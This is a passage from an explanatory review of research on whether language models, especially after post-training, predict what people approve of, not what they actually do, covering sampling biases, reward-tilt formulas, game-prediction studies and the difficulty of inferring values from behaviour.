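The other difficulty is that many of the 500 concepts probably have right-skewed distributions, which would matter even if every reported average were accurate. Most people send a modest number of text messages, for example, but a few send hundreds and raise the mean, so the majority are below it. The same is probably true of parking tickets, lies and money spent on impulse purchases. A model that faithfully picked one person at random would usually give a number below the average. If the ideal is also below the average, that number counts in the test as evidence of a pull towards the ideal.

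The lognormal distribution, a standard model for quantities like these, gives an idea of the size of the problem. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a bell curve. If that curve has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the quantity has

median = e^μ

mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

chance that one draw falls below the mean = Φ(σ/2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With σ = 1, the chance is Φ(0.5), or 69%.

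That is very close to the observed 68%, but the match is partly luck. Random draws with σ = 1 would produce it only if the ideal were low for nearly every concept. The list includes many concepts where more is better, such as planting trees and giving to charity, and for those skewness works against the effect. Each number in the draft is also the mean of ten runs, and the mean of ten independent draws from this distribution falls below the true mean only about 60% of the time.

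The objection is stronger if the model gives a typical amount, such as the median, instead of drawing at random. The median of a right-skewed quantity is below the mean, so the model's answer would stay below the mean however many runs the researchers average. If all the concepts were right-skewed and the ideal was low for 68% of them, a model that always answered with the median would score exactly 68% without any pull towards the ideal.

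Concepts with an ideal above the average can separate the two explanations, because a pull towards the ideal should raise the sample, while skewness should lower it. In the draft's smaller test, the sample was on the ideal's side of the average for 24 of 36 concepts. Its table shows that this was true for 22 of the 30 concepts with an ideal below the average, but only 2 of the 6 with an ideal above it. For exercise, one of those six, GPT-4 gave an average of 7.45 hours a week, an ideal of 8.40 and a sample of 4.55. Six concepts are too few to settle the question, but a general lean towards low numbers fits them better than a lean towards the ideal.

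This objection does not apply to the glubbing test. A bell curve is symmetric, so its mean, median and most common value are all 45. A random draw is equally likely to fall above or below the average, and a model that gives a typical amount will give the average. The researchers also used the same distribution with opposite ideals. A habit of picking low numbers, or any other habit unrelated to the ideal, would affect both conditions and could not produce the ten-hour gap between them. Health information therefore did change which number GPT-4 picked, whatever the 500 concepts show.

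### 3.7 calories a day

The 36-concept test has a more basic flaw: some of GPT-4's samples can't be estimates of anything. GPT-4 put the average number of calories a person eats in a day at 2,400 and the ideal at 2,000, but its sample was 3.7. It also sampled 3.2 hours of sleep a night and $2.88 for the amount a person cheats on their taxes, where it had put the average at $508. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4 took "the first number that comes to mind" literally and ignored the rest of the question.

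The researchers repeated the test at temperature zero, a setting at which a model always chooses the most probable next token. Of the 40 samples, 30 are exactly 3 and the rest lie between 2 and 4. A program that ignored the question and always printed 3 would fall on the ideal side of GPT-4's own average for 24 of the 33 concepts where GPT-4's average and ideal differ. That is 73%, a higher share than GPT-4's in the 500-concept test, even though the program has no values and no knowledge of the world. Its share is high because GPT-4 often puts the ideal at or near zero and the average well above 3.

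The published appendix still contains both tables, and the paper uses the first as evidence for one of its more striking claims, that GPT-4's values don't correlate with people's. Sivaprasad and colleagues compared GPT-4's α̂ for each concept with the α̂ of Bear and colleagues' human participants and found a correlation of −0.02. But if many of the samples have nothing to do with the question, there is no reason to expect GPT-4's α̂ to correlate with anything.

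The formula adds to the problem, because α̂ becomes very large when the average and the ideal are nearly equal. For the number of car washes a year, GPT-4 gave an average of 12.02, an ideal of 12.00 and a sample of 3.34. These values make α̂ 434, while for most concepts it is a single-digit number. If the researchers included that value, this one concept largely determined the correlation.

The ideals are better evidence of a difference between GPT-4 and people, since they don't depend on the samples. GPT-4 gave an ideal of exactly zero for 19 of the 36 concepts, while the human participants' answers averaged zero for only one. For instance, their average ideal for the share of high school students who drink underage was 13.7%. Some of that gap comes from averaging, because a group's mean is zero only if everybody answers zero. Even so, GPT-4's ideals look like the official position on each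 subject, while the participants gave a more relaxed range of answers.

### Recovery times and good grandmothers

To show why the shift might matter in practice, Sivaprasad and colleagues gave GPT-4 35 sets of symptoms and asked how long patients take to recover. In 26 cases, its sample differed from the average in the direction of the ideal, which usually meant a faster recovery. A hospital that planned its beds around these faster recovery times would have too few. For fever, fatigue, nausea and jaundice, GPT-4 reported an average of 4.9 weeks and an ideal of 2.5, and its sample was 4.2.

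However, most of the reported averages end in exactly .5, while many of the samples are whole weeks, so some of the shift could come from how GPT-4 rounds each kind of answer. For chest pain with a heart attack, the average was 12.5 weeks and the sample 12. For a severe cough with a whooping sound, they were 7.5 and 7. Recovery times are also likely to be right-skewed, since a few patients take very long to get better, so a typical sample could fall below the average anyway. Nobody compared the answers with real patients. One of the symptom sets (tremors, stiffness, slowed movement and balance problems) resembles Parkinson's disease, from which people don't recover in 12 weeks or at all. The case illustrates how a lean towards the ideal could do harm, but it isn't good evidence that GPT-4 underestimates recovery times.

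The prototype test gives stronger evidence. GPT-4 rated Bear and Knobe's descriptions of teachers, dogs, grandmothers and so on for how average, how ideal and how good an example each was. The good-example score combined three ratings, the same three used in the human study. This score was on the same side of the average rating as the ideal rating was for 39 of the 46 descriptions where the average and ideal ratings differed.

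The word "good" matters less here than it did with people. On the "prototypical" rating alone, 31 of the 46 descriptions fall on the ideal's side of the average, 13 match the average exactly and 2 fall on the other side. The captivating teacher who grades remarkably fast got 1.0 out of 7 for averageness and 6.5 for being prototypical. The teacher who makes up answers got 3.5 for averageness and 1.5 for being prototypical.

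Skewness is not a concern in this test, but the result could have other explanations. "Average" can mean mediocre as well as common, and a brilliant teacher is not mediocre, however many of them there are. GPT-4 may also have seen Bear and Knobe's paper in training, and the researchers reused its descriptions word for word. The human and model shifts were at least somewhat similar in this test, with a correlation of 0.33.

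### When the sample isn't a draw

All of these models are now old, and no one seems to have published a rerun of the glubbing test on models from 2025 or 2026. Researchers have instead studied an assumption behind the whole approach, that a model asked for a sample produces something like a random draw.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o in 200 separate calls to give answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time. It gave A every time, though it stated the percentages correctly when asked to describe the distribution. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls, and when they ruled out 42, it mostly chose 37. Newer models also favour particular numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose 47 in all 200 calls, and Gemini 3 Flash chose 42 in 91%. GPT-5.4 did much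 better. Its most common answer, 73, made up only 11% of its answers, though that is still far from random.

Gu, De and colleagues at Google DeepMind found similar failures in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026). They asked Gemini 3.0 Pro and other models to draw samples from simple distributions, including a bell curve, and the samples failed statistical tests every time. When models chose from a short list of directions, the order of the list affected the choice. No direction is better than another, so a model's samples can differ greatly from the stated distribution even when there is no ideal to bias them.

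This makes α on its own a poor test of idealising, because α is positive whenever a sample misses the average on the ideal's side, and models miss for many reasons. Comparing opposite ideals is still informative, because a model's favourite numbers should affect both conditions. Those favourites may, however, explain why the shifts vary so much in size. According to the draft, GPT-4 at temperature zero picked 47 when more glubbing was better and 42 when less was. Both are among the numbers that later models favour, so the health information may have switched GPT-4 from one favourite to another instead of moving it smoothly towards the ideal.

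Sivaprasad and colleagues compared base and post-trained Llama models and found that post-training strengthened the shift. That fits *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026), which argues that post-training teaches models to predict endorsed behaviour. But post-training also makes models worse at drawing samples, which complicates the comparison. Jang and colleagues measured the gap between the distribution they asked for and the one they got, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the OLMo 2 family, whose developers published every stage of training, the gap grew from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after training on example responses, 0.41 after training on preferences and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Gu and colleagues found that a post-trained Qwen model put 66% of its probability on a single digit when it was supposed to choose evenly from ten, while its base model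 gave each digit between 5% and 14%.

If a post-trained model settles on one typical answer, it will fall below the mean of a right-skewed quantity more reliably than a base model whose answers vary. When the ideal is low, this would look like a stronger pull towards the ideal. To distinguish a real pull from this effect, researchers would need to give base and post-trained versions of the same model a symmetric distribution, with a high ideal in one condition and a low ideal in the other, and check whether the gap between the two conditions widens after post-training.

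## How training text and post-training pull predictions towards approved behaviour

Either stage of training could bias a language model's predictions towards approved behaviour. Base models learn from text that mixes reports of what people do with opinions about what they should do. Post-training then favours responses that judges prefer, and judges may prefer responses in which people behave well. There is much more evidence about post-training than about training text, but it isn't clear that post-training adds this particular bias.

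### Sentences that describe and approve at once

"A teacher tries to help her students" is what linguists call a generic, a claim about teachers in general made without specifying how many it applies to. Knobe (2024), in *In What Sense are Generics Normative?*, imagines someone saying it to a teacher who has just insulted a student. The speaker is reporting what teachers usually do and also pointing out that this one has fallen short.

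The sentence doesn't simply mean that teachers should help their students, either. Someone who wishes teachers had better taste in music wouldn't say "A teacher has good taste in music". Knobe suggests that such generics refer to the "characteristic ideals" of being a teacher, but admits to not knowing quite what those are. These ideals may not depend on the speaker's values. A pacifist and a warmonger might agree on the ideals of a soldier but disagree about whether living up to them is good. If so, a model would learn from generics what people regard as a proper soldier, which is close to what they approve of but not the same.

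Other sentences make clear which kind of norm they describe. "People often run in the park" is about behaviour, and "You should share with others" is about approval. In *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, Olson and Forbus (2022) built a program that reads such sentences and stores, in separate slots, how common a behaviour is and whether it is obligatory, optional or forbidden. The program can therefore record cheating as both frequent and forbidden. A generic has no word like "often" or "should" to show which slot it belongs in, and language models have no separate slots.

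A base model could learn a blend from such text just by predicting it well. Its training pushes it to match how often different words follow a given context. Suppose that in 70% of the passages containing the words "the normal amount of television is", the writer goes on to report an average, and in the other 30% to recommend an amount. The best prediction is then a mixture:

p(next words) = 0.7 × p(next words in a report) + 0.3 × p(next words in a recommendation)

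If the reports average four hours and the recommendations two, the model's continuations will average 3.4 hours. Bear and Knobe's formula gives the same result with b = 0.3, although no writer in this example blended the two. The model has predicted the text correctly, and 3.4 hours is wrong only if the user wanted to know what people do.

Text also misrepresents behaviour because people write more about the remarkable than the routine, which researchers call reporting bias. If drivers stop at 95% of red lights, and people write about one in 10,000 stops but one in 100 failures to stop, a million red lights would produce 95 mentions of stopping and 500 of not stopping. A model that treated these mentions as a fair sample would estimate that drivers stop at only 16% of red lights. In this example, reporting bias makes people look worse than they are. It can also make them look better, because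 rescues and large donations are remarkable too, so it doesn't alone explain a consistent lean towards the ideal.

Researchers have good evidence that base models match human writing. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) measures perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. Base models had similar perplexity on human text and their own text, but post-trained models had very low perplexity on their own text and much higher perplexity on human text. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (Moon, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that post-training typically raised perplexity on Reddit posts by 50% to 100%.

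Neither study traces the lean towards the ideal to generics or any other kind of sentence. To do that, researchers could train two models on text that differs only in how many generics it contains. The Llama comparison by Sivaprasad and colleagues offers a hint about where the lean comes from. They found that post-training strengthened it, which implies that the base models already had some of it.

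### How a reward tilts a prediction

When developers train a model on a reward model's scores, they usually want high scores without too much change to the model, because one that chases the score alone can end up writing nonsense that happens to score well. They therefore maximise

average reward − β × KL(π, π0)

Here π0 is the model before this stage and π the model after it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π0, and β sets the penalty for moving. The model that does best on this measure, called the optimal policy, is

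π*(x) ∝ π0(x) exp(r(x)/β)

where r(x) is the reward for response x. The sign ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be divided by its total, Z, to make the probabilities add up to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as updating a belief, with the original model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Rearranging the formula gives r(x) = β log(π*(x)/π0(x)) + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward turns the quantity to maximise into β log Z − β × KL(π, π*). Since β log Z is fixed, the quantity is largest when the KL term is smallest, which happens when π equals π*.

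Suppose a model correctly predicts that 40% of people cooperate with a partner who has just cheated them and 60% retaliate. Cooperation scores 1 higher than retaliation, and β is 0.5. The formula multiplies the weight of cooperation, relative to retaliation, by exp(1/0.5), or 7.39:

0.40 × 7.39 = 2.96

2.96 / (2.96 + 0.60) = 0.83

After training, the model predicts that 83% of people cooperate, although people cooperate as often as they did before. The table shows the same calculation for other starting points and penalties.

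| Share who cooperate | Prediction, β = 2 | Prediction, β = 1 | Prediction, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 13% | 28% |
| 40% | 52% | 64% | 83% |
| 90% | 94% | 96% | 99% |

With β at 0.5, the error is 43 points when 40% of people cooperate but less than 9 when 90% do. A reward for approved behaviour therefore distorts predictions little where most people already behave that way. It also never removes the disapproved option. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that the optimal policy gives some probability to every option the original model did. However, how far the reward shifts a real model's predictions is hard to work out from its training settings. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early.

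The formula also leaves out the earlier training on example responses, which can change a model just as much. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tracks how training narrows the range of plausible next tokens when OLMo 2 models write stories. In the 7-billion-parameter model, training on example responses narrowed the range by 42.3% and preference training by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the figures were 14.9% and 25.6%. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compares how two versions of Olmo 3, one for conversation and one for step-by-step reasoning, choose between gambles. The differences seemed to come mainly from the example responses, and the later training stages had no systematic effect.

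Another gap is that judges score the assistant's own replies, while researchers want to predict how other people behave. A judge who likes a cooperative reply is not judging whether a stranger will retaliate in a game. The worked example applies only if a preference the model learned for its own conduct carries over to its predictions about others. This is plausible, since the same network produces both, but it has to be tested.

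### Ten thousand decisions in repeated games

The largest test of this in strategic games is *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, published in March 2026. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models, each pair from the same developer, on 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games. They expected post-trained models to tend to predict what people approve of rather than what they do, which they call a normative bias.

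| Game | The person's decision | Decisions | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Accept or reject a proposed split of a sum of money | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | Buy or refuse a product that the seller profits from whatever its quality | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | Accept a price, reject it or trade with someone else | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Matrix games | Choose one of two moves, ten times in a row | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |
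| All games | | 10,050 | 213 | 22 |

One of the two matrix games was the prisoner's dilemma, in which, whatever the other does, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the other game, the players want to make the same choice but disagree about which.

For each decision, the researchers gave the model the rules and everything that had happened so far, followed by the start of an answer to complete. They read the probability of each possible decision. If a model gave 0.54 to "accept" and 0.36 to "reject", its predicted chance of acceptance was 0.54/0.90, or 60%. They rated a model as the better of a pair if its predictions correlated more strongly with what people did.

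The 120 pairs and four kinds of game gave 480 possible comparisons. The researchers dropped those where either model put less than 80% of its probability on valid decisions, or where neither reached a correlation of 0.3. That left 235, of which base models won 213. Without these filters they won 380 to 100, which is less lopsided but still clear. The pairs are not independent, since 32 come from Alibaba's Qwen family and some share a model, so the tiny p-values in the paper overstate the certainty. But base models also came out ahead in each of the seven largest families.

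In the main comparison, base models continued plain text, while post-trained models got prompts in their developers' conversation format. When both got plain text, the base models' lead fell from 9.7:1 to 5.0:1. When both got the conversation format, which the base models had never been trained on, the lead was 5.3:1. So the difference in format explains part of the lead, but not most of it.

Shapira and colleagues also reworded the prompts for bargaining and negotiation. Across the ten versions that produced enough usable answers, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. They won 105 to 3 when the prompt asked the model to predict what a participant had decided, and 100 to 6 when it described the player as selfish.

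The gap grew with model size. Between models below 3 billion parameters and those with at least 14 billion, the median difference in correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.36 in bargaining, from 0.35 to 0.43 in negotiation, and from 0.04 to 0.11 in the matrix games. But no model predicted decisions well. The highest correlation in any of the repeated games was 0.51, partly because single yes-or-no decisions are hard to predict.

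Shapira and colleagues offer the reward formula as a precise explanation of these results, but the explanation needs an extra assumption, because a uniform tilt would barely affect a correlation. Suppose a base model puts the chance of cooperation in three situations at 20%, 40% and 60%. The tilt in the worked example raises these to 65%, 83% and 92%. All three are now much too high, but they stay in the same order, and a correlation mostly reflects whether predictions rise and fall with people's choices.

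The actual changes were more drastic. In bargaining, the correlation for Meta's Llama 3 70B was 0.35 before post-training and −0.36 after, so the post-trained model tended to give higher chances of acceptance to offers that people rejected. A tilt could do this only if its strength varied from offer to offer in a pattern unlike people's reactions. Rewards could well vary like that, but nobody measured them.

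### Where post-trained models predict better

Post-trained models did better in games with no previous rounds. Shapira and colleagues tested 71 of the pairs on 2,416 matrix games that people played only once, and 90 pairs on 1,001 choices between two lotteries. They also separated the first round of each longer game from the rest.

| Setting | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
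| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Persuasion, first round | 23 | 30 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| Persuasion, later rounds | 31 | 8 |

Shapira and colleagues rightly take the reversals as evidence against a general loss of ability, which should have made the post-trained models worse everywhere. Damage to one particular ability, such as keeping track of how a game has gone, could still explain the worse results.

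The reversals are also less solid than the main result. Of the three first-round results, only bargaining is statistically significant. For the one-shot games, the correlations in the paper's appendix all lie between −0.13 and 0.16. The rule that drops a pair when neither model reaches 0.3 would have removed every pair, so the count of 57 to 14 must rest on another calculation, and readers can't check it against the table. The lottery result depends on the model family. The base model had the higher correlation in 21 of the 32 Qwen pairs, and three were tied.

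Post-trained models might also do better on lotteries because they give fewer wild answers, without reasoning any more like people. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) reports a similar result for the St. Petersburg game, in which the prize doubles with every coin toss until the game ends. The expected winnings are infinite, yet people will pay only a modest amount to play. Training on instructions removed some extreme bids, but when the researchers varied the game to see what drove the bids, they found most of the same underlying patterns as before training.

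The reward formula alone doesn't predict the reversals. If a base model's prediction is already right, any tilt makes it worse, although only slightly where most people behave as judges would like. A tilt can improve a prediction only when the base model was wrong in the opposite direction. If 80% of people cooperate in some game and the base model predicts 40%, a tilt to 83% makes the prediction much more accurate. Researchers would have to compare the predicted percentages with the real ones to find out whether this happened. Comparing correlations wouldn't be enough.

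### Approval, equilibrium and familiarity

Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training improves predictions where people follow norms and worsens them where they don't. But they use "normative" in at least three senses.

Game theory provides one kind of norm, the only kind the researchers measured. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In the one-shot games, people's choices correlated with the equilibrium at 0.62. Post-trained models' predictions correlated with it more strongly than base models' did, with a mean of 0.41 against 0.28.

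Another possible explanation is that the problems are familiar. One-shot games and simple lotteries are standard textbook material, and Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training may reinforce textbook answers. A model could give textbook answers without any bias towards good behaviour.

The third is social approval, the subject of the theory of normative bias, and it can conflict with the first. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to defect, but most people would probably approve of cooperation, so a model that moves towards the equilibrium moves away from what people approve of. In a lottery there is usually nothing to approve or disapprove of. The researchers didn't ask anyone which moves they approved of. Telling the models that the player was selfish didn't help the post-trained ones, though it might have if their only mistake had been to expect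 too much kindness.

A later benchmark suggests that a pull towards approval is at most part of the explanation. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) had eleven language models play economic games. Across studies of the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperate in 20% to 50% of rounds. Every model either cooperated far more than that or never cooperated. Approval could explain the high cooperation, and game theory could explain the lack of it. In another game, players could pay to punish each other, and the models did so in a median of 97% of runs. These results don't suggest that language models are uniformly too nice, although playing a game is different from predicting how people play it.

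Moon and colleagues make the most direct claim about approval, arguing that post-training weakens or removes negative human traits. They call this the Lake Wobegon effect, after the fictional town where all the children are above average. Their main evidence is another team's finding that personas written by post-trained models rarely mention hardship or social difficulties. Their own experiments show that base models given long, detailed life stories can reproduce how much more money Democrats and Republicans give to members of their own party in games. They report no comparison of base and post-trained models on these games, so the experiments support using base models but don't establish the effect.

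The results of Shapira and colleagues also may not fully apply to games between people or to the strongest models. The people in the repeated games were playing against language models. In three of the four kinds of game they weren't told so, and in the matrix games they knew it was possible. This doesn't favour either model in a pair, since both had to predict the same decisions, but people may bargain or retaliate differently against each other. Developers also rarely release the base versions of their best models. The models in all 120 pairs have publicly available weights and at most 72 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the gap keeps growing in the strongest systems.

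### Later tests

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, ran a much broader test two months later. They assembled nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments and measured the probability each model gave to the responses people actually made. Post-training made predictions worse in all three model families and with every type of post-training tested. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained on instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. It was larger in newer models, growing from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving.

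More predictable output alone doesn't explain the decline. In the experiments with a fixed set of options, the models' most likely answers matched people's choices less often after post-training. If the models had only become more confident in the same answers, the match rate would have stayed the same.

Binz and colleagues did not find these reversals. In their study, post-training made predictions worse in every domain, including economic games and risky choices, although Shapira and colleagues had found that it helped with lotteries. The studies used different measures, and overconfidence worsens a probability score but doesn't affect a correlation. The prompts also differed. Shapira and colleagues showed each lottery on its own and predicted what share of people chose each option. Binz and colleagues included everything a participant had done earlier in the session, so a model predicting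 someone's fortieth choice could use the previous thirty-nine. Both results could be explained without any effect of approval if post-training makes models worse at learning from a particular person's earlier choices. That would also fit the switch after the first round of bargaining. Comparing the first choice in each session with later ones would test this explanation.

The largest losses were in reasoning and in language tasks, such as deciding whether a word like "bunkpunk" exists. Nobody disapproves of a person who gets this wrong. Binz and colleagues suggest that post-training teaches models to give correct answers, which makes them worse at predicting people's mistakes. Correctness would be a fourth meaning of "normative". They also tested Centaur, a model trained further on human choices from some of these experiments. Its predictions improved even on tasks it had not seen, so whether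 further training makes a model less like people depends on what the training rewards.

Post-training may also make a model worse at acting like people without reducing its knowledge of them. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, tested three pairs of models on 59 questions about economic issues from a Pew Research Center survey. In one task, the model answered many times as an individual respondent, and the researchers added up the answers. In the other, it stated what percentage of people would choose each option. The table gives the average error, meaning the share of answers that would have to change to match the real survey.

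| Pair | Version | Answering as a respondent | Stating the percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | Base | 26% | 24% |
| Qwen3 14B | Post-trained | 46% | 21% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Base | 25% | 28% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Post-trained | 37% | 29% |
| Olmo 3 32B | Base | 27% | 22% |
| Olmo 3 32B | Post-trained | 43% | 19% |

Base models were much better at answering as a respondent, and post-trained models were slightly better at stating the percentages in two of the three pairs. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model plays a helpful assistant playing a respondent, and that the assistant's character narrows the answers. They also mention a simpler possibility, that post-training makes all output less varied.

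Their distinction leaves a gap in the evidence from the repeated games. Shapira and colleagues read the models' answers from next-word probabilities, even when they asked the models to predict a participant's decision. They did not ask the models what percentage of people would accept the offer, and a post-trained model might have answered that question better than its base version.

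## Why behaviour alone does not show what people value

The games tested how well models predict behaviour. A system that learns from people's choices has to do the reverse and infer what people value from what they do. A video service tries to do this when it recommends more of whatever a customer has watched. Suppose a customer watches four hours of television a night but says that two and a half would be ideal. The service's developers have to decide which of the two amounts to design for, and they can't decide that by collecting a longer viewing history.

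### What people choose, say and endorse

*How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain a person's actions, from normative preferences, the person's actual interests. ("Normative" here does not refer to a group's approval.) Economists usually assume that the two are identical. That is reasonable when a child picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, but less so when a worker puts all her retirement savings into her employer's shares. Workers on average think those shares are safer than a diversified fund, so her choice may only reflect a mistake about risk.

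Enrolment in retirement plans is evidence of a gap between what people do and what they value. Beshears and colleagues describe four companies that switched from having new employees sign up to enrolling them automatically and letting them opt out. Six months after being hired, 25% to 43% of employees were in the plan under the old system, compared with 86% to 96% under the new one. The switch is unlikely to have changed what so many employees wanted, so enrolment alone does not show what they wanted.

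The paper lists five warning signs: passively accepting a default, complexity, lack of personal experience, marketing and delayed consequences. An evening of television can involve several of these, since the next episode may start by itself and the tiredness comes in the morning.

What people say can also differ from what they do. In the US survey that Beshears and colleagues cite, 70% of smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had stopped for at least a day in the past year but failed to quit. Trying to quit takes more effort than saying you want to, so many of these smokers probably meant it. Beshears and colleagues would give such statements some weight without taking them at face value.

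A person's stated wish may still differ from what they would endorse with good information and time to think. The viewer who names two and a half hours may be repeating health advice or trying to impress the interviewer, and might settle on three after more thought.

A short calculation in the paper shows how one person can even reveal two opposite preferences. An investment costs 4 units of satisfaction and brings 6 units one period later, and the person counts anything in the future at half its value. Economists call this present bias. Switching off the television after two and a half hours could be such an investment, with a cost of 4 in lost fun tonight and a benefit of 6 in feeling rested tomorrow. The viewer's net value for switching off depends on when they decide:

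in the morning: −4/2 + 6/2 = +1

in the evening: −4 + 6/2 = −1

Suppose a viewer plans every morning to stop watching early but keeps watching every evening. The plan and the behaviour both reflect real preferences in the economists' sense. Beshears and colleagues conclude that we need a further assumption about which preference should count before we can call either one the viewer's true interest.

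### Four explanations for four hours

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem is general. They start from the premise that behaviour has two hidden causes. One is the reward R, which is how much the person values each action in each situation. The other is the planner p, which turns those values into conduct and includes all the person's skills, habits and biases. The conduct itself is the policy π, a complete list of what the person would do in every situation:

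p(R) = π

An observer can at best learn π. The next premise is that many pairs of p and R produce the same π. In fact every reward does, with a suitable planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and output π regardless. Here are four pairs that fit the viewer's evenings:

| What the viewer values | How the viewer chooses | Hours watched |
|---|---|---|
| Four hours most | Always picks the best option | 4 |
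| Two and a half hours most | Gives tomorrow too little weight | 4 |
| Nothing at all | Follows a fixed habit | 4 |
| Four hours least | Always picks the worst option | 4 |

More observation can't rule any of these out, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows the policy perfectly, including what the viewer would say if asked. Saying that two and a half hours is ideal is one more action to explain, and a viewer who values four hours might say it to please the interviewer. Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of the is-ought gap.

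The last part of the argument is that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits the data, doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any program that describes a planner and a reward needs only one more short instruction, to apply the planner to the reward, to produce the policy. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But three of the four rows need little beyond the policy itself. Their programs would list what the viewer does and add that nothing matters, that whatever the viewer does is best, or that whatever the viewer does is worst. The second row, which most of us would find the most believable, needs extra information about how strong the bias is and when it operates, so Occam's razor counts against it.

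Simplicity also can't distinguish a set of values from its opposite. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses the reward it receives and then does what p would do. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

The reversed pair fits the behaviour equally well, and its two minus signs make the program only slightly longer. In a poker example from the paper, Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think Bob's cards are probably weaker. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that his cards are better. Calling is rational in both cases, although she wants to win in the first and lose in the second.

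The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the believable explanation is complicated, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer only as a conjecture. They point out that biases vary in strength from case to case and that people disagree about what is rational, so a full description would need a lot of detail. Program length also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right pair has a one-letter name, but only if they already knew the right pair. Even if the conjecture is false, the reversed pair remains, so simplicity alone still can't identify what someone values.

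### A standard formula and its hidden assumption

Any system that learns values from behaviour therefore has to assume something about how people choose. A common assumption is Boltzmann rationality, under which people usually pick the better option but make random mistakes:

P(i) = exp(k × U(i)) / Σ exp(k × U(j))

Here P(i) is the chance of choosing option i, U(i) is its value to the person, and the sum runs over all the options. The number k measures how reliably people choose higher-value options. At k = 0 they choose at random, and when k is very large they almost always choose the option they value most.

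*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) justifies the Boltzmann formula with a proof that it adds no assumption about a person's choices beyond their doing nearly as well as possible on average. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) mentions another justification, that the formula describes the best someone can do with limited effort to spend on comparing options. But we can't assume that someone who breaks the same resolution every night is doing nearly as well as possible.

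Rearranging the formula shows how a system would infer values from choices:

U(i) − U(j) = (1/k) × ln(P(i) / P(j))

If k = 1, the viewer with present bias, for whom continuing to watch feels 1 unit better in the evening than switching off, keeps watching on e/(e + 1) of evenings, or 73%. A system that doesn't account for the bias calculates that continuing is worth ln(73/27), or about 1 unit, more than switching off. But if tomorrow should count as much as tonight, switching off is worth 2 units more (6 − 4). The system ranks the two options in the wrong order, and more data would make it more confident in that ranking.

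Another value of k would change the size of the inferred difference but not its direction. The formula always gives the highest value to whatever a person does most often. If developers fit one set of values to a whole population, the formula gives the highest value to the most common choice. The formula itself produces this common-is-good error, whatever data the system sees. As *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) points out, a model that can't explain people's behaviour when their values are known can't recover their values from behaviour either.

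### Gambles, sweets and electric shocks

Language models seem to make a similar assumption, although nobody wrote this formula into them. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested five models, first on predicting choices and then on inferring preferences from choices.

The researchers used a dataset of 13,006 problems in which at least 15 people chose between two gambles. They kept the 9,831 problems that stated the probabilities and gave people feedback. They defined the rational choice as the gamble with the higher expected value, which is its average payout over many plays. A 60% chance of $10 has an expected value of $6, yet many people would rather have a certain $5. The models predicted what a person would choose, either immediately or after reasoning step by step. The table gives the correlation of the models'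 predictions with the rational choice and with people's actual choices.

| Model | Expected value, immediate | Expected value, after reasoning | People's choices, immediate | People's choices, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | 0.76 | not tested | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
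| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

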